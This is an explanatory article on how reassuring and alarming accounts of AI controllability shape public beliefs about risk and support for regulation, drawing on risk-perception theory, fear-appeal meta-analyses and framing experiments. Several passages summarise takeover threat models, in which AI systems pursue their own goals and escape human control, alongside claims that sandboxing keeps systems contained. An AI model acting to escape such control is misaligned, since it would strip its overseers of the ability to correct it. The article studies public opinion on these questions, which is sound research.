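# How Reassuring and Alarming Accounts of AI Controllability Affect Public Beliefs About Risk

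## The two framings and how their effects are measured

A *reassuring frame* is a message that presents artificial intelligence (AI) as a tool, or at least as something that people and institutions can control. An *alarming frame* presents AI as acting autonomously and says it may escape human control and cause severe harm. A *framing effect* is a change in belief or opinion caused by which considerations a message emphasises. Researchers, campaign groups and pollsters have looked for such effects in what the public believes about AI's dangers and in what it wants governments to do about them. Older evidence comes from nuclear power, genetically modified food and vaccines, since governments and companies spent years telling the public that each was safe.

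Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, gave a full version of the reassuring account in September 2026 on *The Ezra Klein Show*, a *New York Times* podcast. 董 (2026) summarised the interview for Chinese readers in *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决*. According to this summary, Huang regards AI as software with an objective that people have given it. He thinks it has no will and that engineers can make it safe by isolating it or running it in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach.

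In November Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and one person would have as little chance of stopping them as of stopping the US military.

Huang described AI as a tool with a function, while Christiano described it as an agent with its own aims, and they disagreed about whether people could stop it. They also discussed different periods. Engineers can isolate present software, but Christiano was forecasting systems that may exist by 2029. Someone could accept that sandboxes contain today's models and still share Christiano's worry.

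### Kind, control and institutions

Both accounts tend to bundle three claims that can be true or false separately:

1. What AI is: a tool that does what its users direct, or an agent that pursues goals.
2. Whether people can direct, correct or shut down the system, which is its *controllability*.
3. Whether the companies and governments in charge will actually exercise that control.

Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. A chemical plant on fire may be beyond anyone's control even though it has no goals, while a prisoner has goals but is under control. A company can also have a working off switch and decline to use it because a competitor is catching up.

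Huang was least reassuring about institutions. According to 董, he thinks AI laboratories put about 80 per cent of their effort into capabilities and 20 per cent into safety evaluation, and that they should gradually reverse the ratio. Dina (2026) reports in *'Don't ship the product'* that he told Klein that laboratories which cannot control their models should not ship them, and that he backed auditors. Much of the alarming account consists of doubt that rival companies will take this advice.

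Other reassurance makes none of the three claims. Huang put the chance of the world ending by 2030 at "0%" in a CBS interview, according to Hong's *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (2026). President Donald Trump called AI takeover "a HOAX" that same month, according to Hong's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil to AI* (2026). Both men denied the outcome without saying what would prevent it. A listener might conclude either that control is secure or that AI is too weak to need controlling.

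Morris (2026), in *VET*, sorts American media narratives about AI into Hype, Doom, Denial and Normalcy, according to how good or bad, how capable, and how fast-moving they make AI look. In Hype narratives, very powerful systems will cure diseases and bring abundance. A message like this, which describes AI's benefits without addressing control, is a *favourable message*. An experiment that uses one does not test reassurance about control.

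### Where the two accounts come from

Accounts of AI were already divided into alarming and hopeful ones before today's chatbots. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 scholars in the summer of 2020, who described the dominant stories as split between threat and a shallow faith in AI as the solution to everything. The hopeful stories were mostly favourable messaging, and a developed argument that people can keep AI under control became prominent later.

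The alarming account made headlines on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories wanted governments to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. They included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The statement doesn't mention control or autonomy, so readers learn how bad the outcome could be but have to imagine how it would happen. They could as easily picture a terrorist using AI to design a virus as an AI acting on its own plans. Morris adds that some signatories may have meant only that the risk was above zero, perhaps over a very long period, while headlines suggested that extinction might be near.

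The best-known statement of the reassuring view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor. They call AI "a tool that we can and should remain in control of". This phrase combines two claims, that AI is a tool and that people can stay in control of it, with a prescription that they should. Narayanan and Kapoor add that staying in control requires neither drastic policy nor technical breakthroughs.

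Narayanan and Kapoor restated their reasoning in September 2025 on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They argue that many steps lie between a new capability and its effect on society. Harm arises when someone deploys a system, so individuals, companies and regulators all have chances to intervene. Many of the limits on an AI system's power, such as those set by law and organisations, also lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. They conclude that people can control AI without first achieving alignment, which means making its goals match human values, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Their case for control therefore does not depend on AI being a mere tool, and they do not expect its effects to be mild, since they compare it to electricity.

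In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputed six of the essay's theses, including the claim that control without alignment is enough.

In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a book presenting the alarming account in its strongest form, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI Frontiers (2025) summarizes the book as arguing that humanity will, by default, build superhuman AI and then lose control of it. In Morris's reconstruction of the argument, such systems would develop their own goals, be able to defeat humans in pursuing them, and be too complex for humans to control. The book's campaign page, *March to Stop Superintelligence*, limits the conclusion to a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" and roughly the present understanding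 of AI. The page also cites "institutional conduct", on the grounds that companies are racing to build something they do not understand.

Yudkowsky and Soares hold that people cannot control superintelligence once it exists but can still decide not to build it. They want a treaty banning it, and they point out that humanity has already backed away from the largest nuclear warheads and some of the most dangerous bioweapons. A message that leaves out the possibility of not building superintelligence is bleaker than theirs.

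These disputes about kind and policy also appear in everyday discussion. For *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts and interviewed 57 AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. They found three recurring debates: how developers create AI, whether it is a passive tool or a "digital mind", and whether to slow it down or speed it up. They also repeat earlier scholars' warning that talk of machine autonomy can obscure how the choices of people who build and deploy a system lead to harm.

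Studies of this kind can show which frames people use, but not whether a frame changed a reader's mind. The scholars whom Chubb and colleagues interviewed believed that the dominant stories mislead the public, but testing that belief requires an experiment.

### How a framing experiment works

As a made-up example, suppose researchers randomly split 2,000 adults into two groups of 1,000. One group reads an article about Christiano's lecture. The other, the control group, reads an article of the same length about gardening. Everyone then rates how worried they are about AI, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). The first group averages 3.4 and the control group 3.2, so the researchers estimate that the article about the lecture raised worry by 0.2 points.

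Random assignment lets researchers say that an article raised worry. Outside an experiment, people who read about AI takeover may well have been worried already, so comparing them with non-readers could mistake that existing worry for an effect of the article. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics, prior worry and every other trait, including those nobody thought to measure. Any later difference in worry between the groups comes from the article or from chance.

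Researchers need the control group to tell which framing changed people's beliefs. If they compared only a reassuring article (average 3.1) with an alarming one (3.4), they would see a difference of 0.3 but not know whether the alarming article had frightened people, the reassuring one had calmed them, or both.

The articles themselves are harder to get right. Suppose the alarming text describes an agent that nobody can stop, built by reckless companies, and the reassuring text describes a tool that engineers can isolate, built by careful companies. The texts then differ in the kind of system, how controllable it is, and how responsible its developers are. The experiment can still show that the two texts affect beliefs differently, but the researchers will not know which of these differences caused the effect. The same problem arises if one text quotes a Nobel laureate and the other quotes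 someone who sells computer chips, because the source then differs as well as the message.

### Risk perception and regulation support

Researchers also have to choose what to ask people after they see a message. *Risk perception* is a person's judgement of how likely and how severe a harm is. *Regulation support* is stated approval of rules on AI, from testing requirements to a pause or a ban. A message can change one without changing the other, although some theories of risk perception link them closely.

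Trust is one reason. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, reviewed surveys mainly from North America and Europe. They found that people generally support careful management and regulation of AI, but have low to moderate trust in technology companies, and often in governments, to do it well. Someone newly frightened of AI may see no point in regulation if they distrust the regulator. Someone who isn't frightened may still want AI tested for the same reason they want cars tested. If most participants already favour regulation, an alarming article can't increase support much, even if it makes them more afraid.

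Real messages also tend to combine a claim about risk with a policy argument. According to Hong, Huang told CBS that safety is primarily an engineering issue and that companies should answer to existing law before lawmakers write new rules for AI. If viewers of that interview became less supportive of new rules, the cause could be reduced fear or his legal argument. To separate these effects, an experimenter would need versions with and without the legal argument.

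Dreksler and colleagues caution that survey results depend heavily on how researchers frame a question, whom they sample and when they ask. They also note that what people think about something differs from how they feel about it, and neither translates directly into action.

### Reading the numbers

Published experiments often report the 0.2 in the example as a *regression coefficient*. The researchers fit an equation,

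$$Y = a + bT + e$$

where $Y$ is a person's rating, $T$ is 1 for someone who read the alarming article and 0 for someone in the control group, and $e$ is everything else that makes people differ. The best-fitting $a$ is the control group's average, 3.2. The best-fitting $b$, the coefficient, is the gap between the two averages, 0.2. Analysts often add terms for age or party, which can make the estimate more precise and leave its meaning the same.

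An average change of 0.2 points on a five-point scale is one twentieth of the four-point range. If one reader in five moved up by one point and the rest did not change, the average would rise by 0.2.

A *standardised effect* makes results from different scales comparable. Researchers calculate it by dividing the gap between the two groups' average ratings by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings spread around the average. If the gap is 0.2 points and the standard deviation is 1.25, the standardised effect is 0.2 ÷ 1.25 = 0.16. A shift of 4 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25 also gives 0.16. By a common convention in psychology, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. At 0.16, the two groups' ratings overlap almost entirely. If one person were picked at random from each group, the reader of the alarming article would be the more worried of the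 two only 54 or 55 times in 100, assuming the ratings follow a bell curve.

Chance alone will also produce gaps between the groups. With a thousand people in each group and a spread of 1.25, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the example's effect runs from about 0.09 to 0.31, so the effect is probably real, but its size is fairly uncertain. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce a gap at least that large less than 5 per cent of the time. This rule is safe enough for one question, but if they ask twenty unrelated questions and the article affects none of the answers, the probability of at least one "significant" result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent.

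A *correction for multiple tests* makes the threshold for each test stricter to offset the greater chance of a false positive. The simplest version divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests, so each of the twenty must meet a threshold of 0.25 per cent. Small but real effects may miss this threshold, so a result that disappears after correction is weak evidence that the article had no effect. Some teams also *preregister* a study by publicly committing to their hypotheses and analysis before they collect the data. This prevents them from later picking whichever of the twenty questions gave the most favourable result.

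These calculations don't show how long an effect lasts. Participants often answer within minutes of reading an article, while it is fresh in their minds and before they have heard anyone dispute it. Outside the survey, they might skim the article, forget most of it and hear opposing views within days. Researchers can test whether the effect lasts by questioning the same people again some weeks later. If the gap has shrunk from 0.2 to 0.05, most of the effect measured in the first survey was temporary.

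### Persuasion and truth

Whether a message persuades people is a separate question from whether it is true. This is easy to accept but also easy to forget, because people on both sides of this debate attack the other side's message for its grounds, motives and effects all at once.

When Klein raised Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI causes societal collapse, Huang replied that the figure was "not grounded on science" and that such predictions "are hurtful". Scribner (2026) notes in *Enough predictions* that Hinton himself had called such estimates a "wild guess". Huang's first objection is about evidence, and it applies equally to his own estimate of 0 per cent. The second is about how the prediction affects people who hear it, and a forecast could hurt or comfort them whether or not it is well founded.

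The speakers' motives are a further complication. Huang suspects that executives who issue warnings have "ulterior reasons". Hong observes that full-speed AI development sells Nvidia's chips, and that fear of rogue AI agents would also sell chips, through spending on cybersecurity. An audience that knows this may discount what Huang says, although his financial interest does not make him wrong. An experiment could measure how much the audience discounts it.

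Morris worries that Doom narratives may lead the public to overestimate the probability of extremely unlikely events. An experiment can test whether these narratives raise readers' estimates. But Morris also assumes that the true probability is very low, and supporting that assumption requires evidence about AI systems and the people who run them, which a survey of readers cannot provide.

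## What theories of risk perception predict

Morris's worry about Doom narratives assumes that a story about losing control of AI makes the danger seem larger. Research on how laypeople judge hazards gives some reason to expect this. Experts commonly define a risk as the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. By that definition, a factory that kills one worker every year is as risky as one with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 1,000 people. Laypeople usually judge the two differently, and in the 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues began studying what else laypeople take into account.

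### Dread and the demand for regulation

Their *psychometric* method used questionnaires in which participants rated dozens of hazards, such as nuclear power, handguns and bicycles, for overall risk and for qualities such as how new, voluntary or controllable each one was. Many of these ratings were correlated. For example, people usually rated hazards they considered voluntary as controllable too. Slovic could therefore condense the qualities into two main dimensions, which he described in *Perception of risk* (1987). *Dread* combines a perceived lack of control with catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. *Unknown risk* covers hazards that seem new, hard to observe, poorly understood and slow to show their harm.

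In an early survey of 30 hazards, laypeople's risk judgements could be predicted almost perfectly from how much they dreaded each hazard, how deadly they thought a mishap would be and how many deaths they expected. Experts' judgements were unrelated to any of the nine qualities in the survey. Slovic also found that the more people dreaded a hazard, the more they wanted strict regulation to reduce it.

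An AI takeover has nearly every feature of a risk that is both dreaded and unknown, while a tool that does what its user directs is closer to a familiar, little-dreaded risk such as a bicycle. The alarming frame should therefore raise risk perception and support for regulation, and the reassuring frame should lower both.

Slovic's data don't show that telling people AI is uncontrollable will make them want it regulated. The data show a correlation across hazards, and hazards such as nuclear power and bicycles differ in many ways besides controllability. People who are told AI is uncontrollable might instead decide that regulators can't control it either, and give up on the subject.

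### Fear with and without a remedy

Kim Witte, a communication researcher, built a theory around this kind of reaction. In *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992) she proposed the *extended parallel process model* to explain why frightening messages persuade people in some studies and *backfire* in others, moving them in the direction opposite to the one intended. Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, extended the model to environmental and technological hazards. It has three steps:

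1. A person judges the threat: how severe the harm would be, and how likely it is to reach them. If the threat seems trivial or irrelevant, they ignore the message.
2. If the threat seems serious, they judge the remedy. *Efficacy* is the belief that a proposed response to a threat works and that people can carry it out. When a message offers no remedy, people fall back on past experience and on what they already believe.
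3. If efficacy outweighs the threat, people try to control the danger by changing their attitudes, intentions or behaviour. If the threat outweighs efficacy, they try to control their fear. They avoid the subject, deny the danger or complain of manipulation.

Witte uses the term *critical point* for the level of threat at which people switch responses. In an invented example, a man rates his confidence in AI regulation at 5 out of 7. A message that raises his sense of threat from 2 to 4 increases his support for regulation. A scarier message that raises it to 6 takes him past the critical point, so he decides he would rather not think about AI at all and supports regulation less than he would after the milder message.

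By this account, an alarming message about AI needs a believable remedy. Christiano's comparison with the US military, heard alone, implies that resistance would be hopeless. Yudkowsky and Soares offer a treaty as a remedy, but it will motivate only readers who think governments could agree on one and enforce it. Researchers have since tried combining fear with hope in messages about AI.

Reassurance is more complicated, because "people can control AI" could affect how people judge either the threat or the remedy. Someone who isn't worried may take it to confirm that there is no threat. Witte's example is radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses and causes lung cancer. Testing for it was cheap and simple, but householders assumed that their levels were below average, and few responded to official warnings. Someone who is already frightened may instead take the statement as evidence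 that a remedy exists, and become more willing to support it.

Witte's evidence on frightened audiences comes from the aftermath of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, when European authorities told people that their own countries' reactors were safe. In a French poll near two nuclear power stations, about 11 per cent of respondents wanted information on the risk of an accident, another 40 per cent wanted to know how the authorities would protect them if one happened, and 43 per cent asked about preventing accidents and about the effects of radioactivity. Witte concludes that the authorities minimised the threat when people wanted to know what to do about it.

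Witte's model fits politics less well than it fits health. She counts angry protests by a reactor's neighbours as a way of controlling fear, yet a pollster would probably record those protesters as strong supporters of regulation. Her main examples are things people do to protect themselves, such as wearing sunscreen, whereas nobody can regulate AI alone. People can still easily tick "support" in a survey, even if they doubt that regulation will work. The denial that the model predicts is therefore more likely to affect whether they join a campaign than whether they approve of a law.

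### What the fear-appeal experiments found

A *fear appeal* is a message that describes a danger to persuade people to follow a recommendation. The meta-analysis *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 participants, into one estimate. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction by 0.29 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). That would be about 0.36 points on a five-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.25.

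Messages that included an efficacy statement had an average effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for those without one. These averages come from different studies, so something other than the efficacy statement may account for part of the gap. The results support a weaker version of Witte's claim: fear appeals are more persuasive when they offer a remedy, but they usually persuade somewhat without one. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired on average.

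*A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), an earlier paper that Witte co-wrote, found that people reacted most defensively when a strong fear appeal came with a low-efficacy message. Both results can be true, because some readers may turn defensive while others change their minds, leaving a small positive average.

Omitting a remedy is also different from telling people that none will work. *Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) treats the two separately, whereas Tannenbaum and colleagues put them in one category. Some experiments in the 2015 database suggest the distinction matters. Wong and Cappella (2009) found an effect on intentions of 0.81 when efficacy was high and −0.01 when it was low. Self and Rogers (1990) found effects of 0.64 and −0.55, although the negative result could be chance because each comparison had only 42 people. Saying that nobody could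 stop an AI takeover is closer to these low-efficacy conditions than to leaving out the remedy.

The meta-analysis found little evidence that a message can be too frightening. In 21 samples, highly frightening messages did about as well as moderately frightening ones (difference −0.05, confidence interval −0.34 to 0.24). But the interval is wide and the comparison mixes messages with different levels of efficacy, so it cannot rule out a critical point for people with moderate confidence in the remedy.

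Messages that stressed both how severe a harm was and how exposed the audience was had an effect of 0.39, compared with 0.23 for those that stressed only severity. The Center for AI Safety's statement resembles the less effective kind, since it didn't explain how the harm would reach its readers.

These numbers are a poor guide to the size of any effect on AI policy. Of the 248 samples, 202 concerned health, mostly personal behaviour such as smoking, condom use and cancer screening. Only 13 dealt with the environment or society, and their average effect of 0.24 had a confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.45. More than half the samples consisted of university students. The direction of the effect probably does carry over, so a frightening message with a remedy should increase support for that remedy.

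### Trust in the people in charge

Whether a remedy seems credible depends partly on who would carry it out. Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, argued that conflicts over risk arise more from distrust than from public ignorance, and that trust is easier to destroy than to create. He asked students how invented news items about a nuclear power plant would affect their trust in its managers. Bad news had much larger effects than good news. The only good news with a substantial effect was that a board of local citizens and environmentalists had gained legal authority to shut the plant down.

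Slovic's *asymmetry principle* holds that trust is easier to lose than to gain, partly because accidents are definite events that get wide publicity, while safe operation gets little. If the principle holds for AI, a company will gain little trust by saying its models are under control, and could lose much more from one publicised failure. Telling people that outsiders have the power to switch a system off should reassure them more than telling them that the company has good intentions.

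Later surveys found the same pattern but complicated the explanation. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, asked 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food and found that negative events affected trust more than positive ones. But people who already distrust an industry may find bad news about it easier to believe, so some of the asymmetry may come from their prior beliefs. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) found in two surveys, about nuclear power and the food supply, that the type of news and people's initial trust both mattered. Reassurance about AI could therefore work only on people who trust technology companies, and Dreksler and colleagues' finding of low to moderate trust in these companies suggests that many people don't.

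Trust seems to matter most when people know little about a hazard. In *Perception of Hazards*, Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich (2000) asked participants to rate 25 technologies and activities for risk, benefit, their own knowledge and their trust in those responsible. For hazards that participants knew little about, greater trust was correlated with lower perceived risk and higher perceived benefit. For familiar hazards, trust was not significantly correlated with either. Siegrist and Cvetkovich inferred that people substitute trust for knowledge.

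Few people can check whether a sandbox would contain an advanced AI system, so most would have to decide whether to believe an engineer who says it would. But they can judge a chatbot's everyday mistakes for themselves. The effect of reassurance should therefore depend more on who gives it when the subject is losing control of future systems than when it is the safety of current products. The evidence linking trust to perceived risk is only correlational, and people may trust an industry because they already think its products are safe.

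### How concern spreads

People usually learn what experts say about a hazard through journalists, campaigners, officials and friends, each of whom passes on only some of the information. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, call these intermediaries "stations" and argue that they can strengthen or weaken concern. Their leading example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. They thought the radiation was unlikely to kill anyone, but the accident led to stricter rules, greater opposition to nuclear power and reduced operation of reactors worldwide. Concern can also shrink as information is passed on, which happened with radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt.

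Kasperson and colleagues expect concern to grow with the amount of coverage, expert disagreement and drama, and to depend on the images the story brings to mind. Even accurate, balanced coverage can raise concern. They doubt that reassuring claims can offset frightening ones, and cite the physicist Alvin Weinberg's remark that it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them. A public argument between Huang and Christiano could therefore leave people more worried than if neither had spoken.

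People also read events as signs of how well somebody is managing a risk. In one of the paper's examples, when an official resigns "in conscience", the public may conclude that the managers are hiding something. When a regulator says that a water contaminant poses a very low risk compared with others, people may conclude that the managers don't care who gets hurt. If audiences react this way to AI, a safety researcher's resignation could alarm people even without any argument about takeover, and a dismissive statement from a chief executive could raise concern. In later experiments on vaccines, denying a risk made people perceive it as greater.

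The speaker also matters. Kasperson and colleagues expect audiences to find Nobel laureates and independent scientists more credible than a nuclear industry press release. That would favour Hinton over Huang, whatever the merits of their arguments.

"The Social Amplification of Risk: A Conceptual Framework" calls its framework "fledgling". The framework is hard to refute because it is broad enough to attribute either a rise or a fall in concern to "stations", the people and institutions that pass on information about risk. The claim that expert disagreement increases concern is more useful, because an experiment could prove it wrong.

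### Hearing both accounts

Political scientists who study framing expect a different result from such a dispute. For *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Dennis Chong and James Druckman ran experiments about limits on urban growth and an extremist group's right to hold a rally. They first had people rate how persuasive various arguments were, then showed participants different combinations of strong and weak ones. A strong argument heard alone changed opinions. Two equally strong arguments on opposite sides largely cancelled out, leaving people closer to views that matched their own values. An argument's strength mattered much more than repetition. A weak argument set against a strong one sometimes pushed opinion further towards the strong side.

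If the reassuring and alarming accounts of AI are about equally strong, people who hear both should end up about as worried as people who hear neither. But a reassuring argument that the audience finds weak, perhaps because the speaker sells AI chips, could leave people more worried than if they had heard no reassurance. An experimenter could test the prediction of equal worry against the amplification theory by giving one group both accounts and another group an unrelated text. Equal worry in the two groups would support Chong and Druckman, and greater worry among those who read both accounts would support Kasperson and colleagues.

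In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman found that when days or weeks separated competing messages, most people gave more weight to the latest one because the effect of the earlier one had faded. People who had thought carefully about the first message were more likely to stick with it. A reader who sees a warning in May and a reassurance in September may therefore end up calmer than one who sees both together.

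The table lists predictions that experiments and historical cases could contradict.

| What people hear | Predictions | Do the theories disagree? |
|---|---|---|
| AI may escape control, but a workable remedy exists | Psychometric and extended parallel process models: more support for regulation | No |
| AI may escape control, and nothing can be done | Psychometric model: more support. Extended parallel process model: denial, with little or no gain in support | Yes |
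| People can control AI | Psychometric model: less worry and less support. Extended parallel process model: less support from the unworried, possibly more from the frightened. Social amplification: more worry if the speaker seems indifferent | Yes |
| A company's promise of safety, or news of its failure | Asymmetry principle: the failure affects trust more. Later surveys: initial trust also matters | Partly |
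| Both accounts together | Social amplification: more worry than with no message. Competing frames: equally strong accounts cancel out | Yes |

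## Experiments with alarming and favourable news texts

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) compared hopeful and frightening messages about AI in a survey of 1,936 American adults in March 2020, before ChatGPT existed. One group read a *social progress* sentence, which said that AI can "make people safer, improve lives, and solve many of the world's problems". Another read a *Pandora's box* sentence, which said that AI "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity". The remaining participants read both sentences or neither. Everyone then answered questions about developing AI, funding it publicly and banning it, and the researchers averaged their answers into a support score from 0 to 4.

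The average was 2.59 after the hopeful sentence, 2.41 after the frightening one and 2.50 after neither. Only the difference between the hopeful and frightening sentences was statistically significant, with a standardised effect of 0.17, so neither sentence had a detectable effect compared with no message. People who read both averaged 2.55. This is consistent with Chong and Druckman's finding that equally strong opposing arguments largely cancel out, although there was little to cancel because neither sentence had moved people much by itself.

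Pictures mattered only in combination with the sentences. Support was highest (2.70) among people who saw the hopeful sentence with images of Amazon's and Apple's voice assistants, and lowest (2.22) among those who saw the frightening sentence with images of Skynet and Ultron, film AIs that attack humanity. The half-point gap probably overstates the effect, because it compares the highest and lowest of sixteen groups of about 120 people each.

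Bingaman and colleagues suspected that single sentences were too weak a treatment. In May 2024 other researchers gave Americans mock news articles of just over 400 words. One article described how AI would bring better diagnoses, more efficient work, safer streets and personalised teaching. The other covered the same topics but described the risks of mistakes, surveillance and students never learning to write. A control group read only a one-sentence definition of AI. About 3,000 people took part.

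The articles had much clearer effects. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how good or bad AI would be for jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life. The favourable article raised the average by 0.40 and the unfavourable one lowered it by 0.80, or about 7 and 13 per cent of the six-point range. Ratings of whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks shifted by 0.24 and −0.67. Reading one news article can evidently change what people report believing. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) included a set of "Doomsday" articles to check for this effect.

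Bad news had a larger effect than good news in this experiment, as it did in Slovic's study of trust in a nuclear plant's managers, but the procedure may explain part of the difference. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but they couldn't filter the control group this way because it had no article. If the remaining readers were warier of AI than those removed, the favourable article would seem less effective than it was, and the unfavourable one more effective.

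### Effects on support for regulation

The May 2024 survey also asked how important it was for the federal government to regulate AI's further development. The unfavourable article raised the average answer by 0.21 points, or 3.5 per cent of the scale's range. This was about a quarter of the article's effect on beliefs about AI's impact. The researchers had predicted that the favourable article would reduce support for regulation, but it had no significant effect.

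Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found a similar gap between beliefs and policy views on the narrower subject of AI's environmental effects. Each of the 2,142 American participants read that AI could cut energy use in buildings by about 8 per cent by 2050, read that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland, or read nothing. On a scale from −100 to 100, the favourable text raised belief that AI would help the environment by 20.5 points and the unfavourable text lowered it by 29.4. Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies, rated on the same scale, moved about a fifth as far, falling by 4.2 points with the favourable text and rising by 5.4 with the unfavourable one.

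Brodeur and colleagues' test doesn't establish the claim in their abstract that positive messaging lowered support for regulation. The *p-value*, the probability of so large a gap by chance alone, was 0.069, above the usual threshold of 0.05. It was also *one-sided*, meaning that it counts only chance gaps in the predicted direction. The ordinary two-sided value would be twice as large, about 0.14. The increase in support after the unfavourable text had a one-sided p-value of 0.027, or about 0.054 two-sided, which is also just above the threshold. One-sided tests are legitimate here because the researchers preregistered the directions they expected. Still, the evidence that the unfavourable text raised support for regulation is modest, and the evidence that the favourable text lowered it is weaker.

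Support for regulation had limited room to rise, since the control group already averaged 41.65, but that can't explain why favourable texts failed to lower it. One possible reason is that Brodeur and colleagues' favourable text did not argue against government action. It put the energy savings at 40 per cent if AI was combined with efficiency policies and low-carbon power. The same text raised support for subsidising AI-run heating and cooling by 15.4 points, more than three times its effect on support for regulation. A message may shift opinion most on the policy it argues for, and none of these texts argued for or against regulating AI.

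Brodeur and colleagues also attributed each text to either a scientist or a news outlet, and found that the source made almost no difference. Neither source was selling anything, so the experiment did not test whether an audience would discount reassurance from a chip company.

### Headlines about catastrophe

An article about surveillance or electricity is unfavourable to AI, but it is not an alarming frame in the sense used in Christiano's lecture. Hoes and Gilardi came closer to testing such a frame. They studied *existential risk*, the risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control of its future, and described the narrative about it as one in which advancing AI systems could escape human control.

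Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three preregistered experiments with a total of 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice. One group read five headlines about existential threats, each with a short opening text. Another read five about *immediate harms*, meaning harms already occurring or close at hand, such as bias and misinformation. A third read five about AI's beneficial capabilities, and a control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the results.

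The table shows the effects of the existential headlines compared with no headlines. The adjusted p-values correct for multiple tests, which matters because Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three studies.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Share of range | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | 0.28 | 7.0% | below 0.005 |
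| | 3 | 1–5 | 0.25 | 6.3% | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | 0.31 | 3.4% | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | 0.18 | 4.5% | below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | 0.12 | 3.0% | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | 0.14 | 1.6% | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | 0.36 | 4.0% | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | 0.07 | 0.8% | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | −4.7% | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | 0.11 | 1.2% | 0.67 |

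The existential headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, with an effect of 0.25 on a scale from 1 to 5. That is one sixteenth of the range, the same average change as if one reader in four had moved up by a point. On the ten-point scale, the effect was about half as large relative to the range and was no longer significant after the correction.

The capability question was ambiguous because it asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each harm. A high rating could mean that a catastrophe was possible or probable. Hoes and Gilardi noticed the problem after Study 1 and added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. But the effects they report for existential harm all come from the capability question. Someone could read the five headlines and accept that AI might be able to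 destroy humanity without thinking it any more likely to happen by 2034.

After these warnings, participants still worried more about immediate harms than existential ones. In Study 3, they rated existential harms as less likely and AI as less capable of causing them. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a message test run by campaigners, also found that existential risk was the weakest theme. Yet participants in Study 3 rated the impact of existential harms, if they occurred, about the same as that of immediate harms. This is hard to understand if they were picturing human extinction, so some may have pictured something milder.

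Study 2 also measured support for AI governance and policies, and the earlier studies included a petition for responsible AI development. The published article focuses on capability, likelihood and impact, and does not report effects on that support or on the petition. It therefore leaves open whether headlines about extinction make people want more regulation, the outcome on which Slovic's and Witte's theories differ most.

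An evening's discussion exposes people to much more than five headlines do. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk and two-sided conversation about AI existential risk. The median probability that people gave to existential risk from advanced AI developed unimpeded rose from 50 to 70 per cent, and people who already knew more about the subject shifted less. But the audience had chosen to attend and started out far more worried than most of the public is likely to be, and the survey had no control group. The result therefore doesn't justify expecting a 20-point rise from showing the same talk to a random sample.

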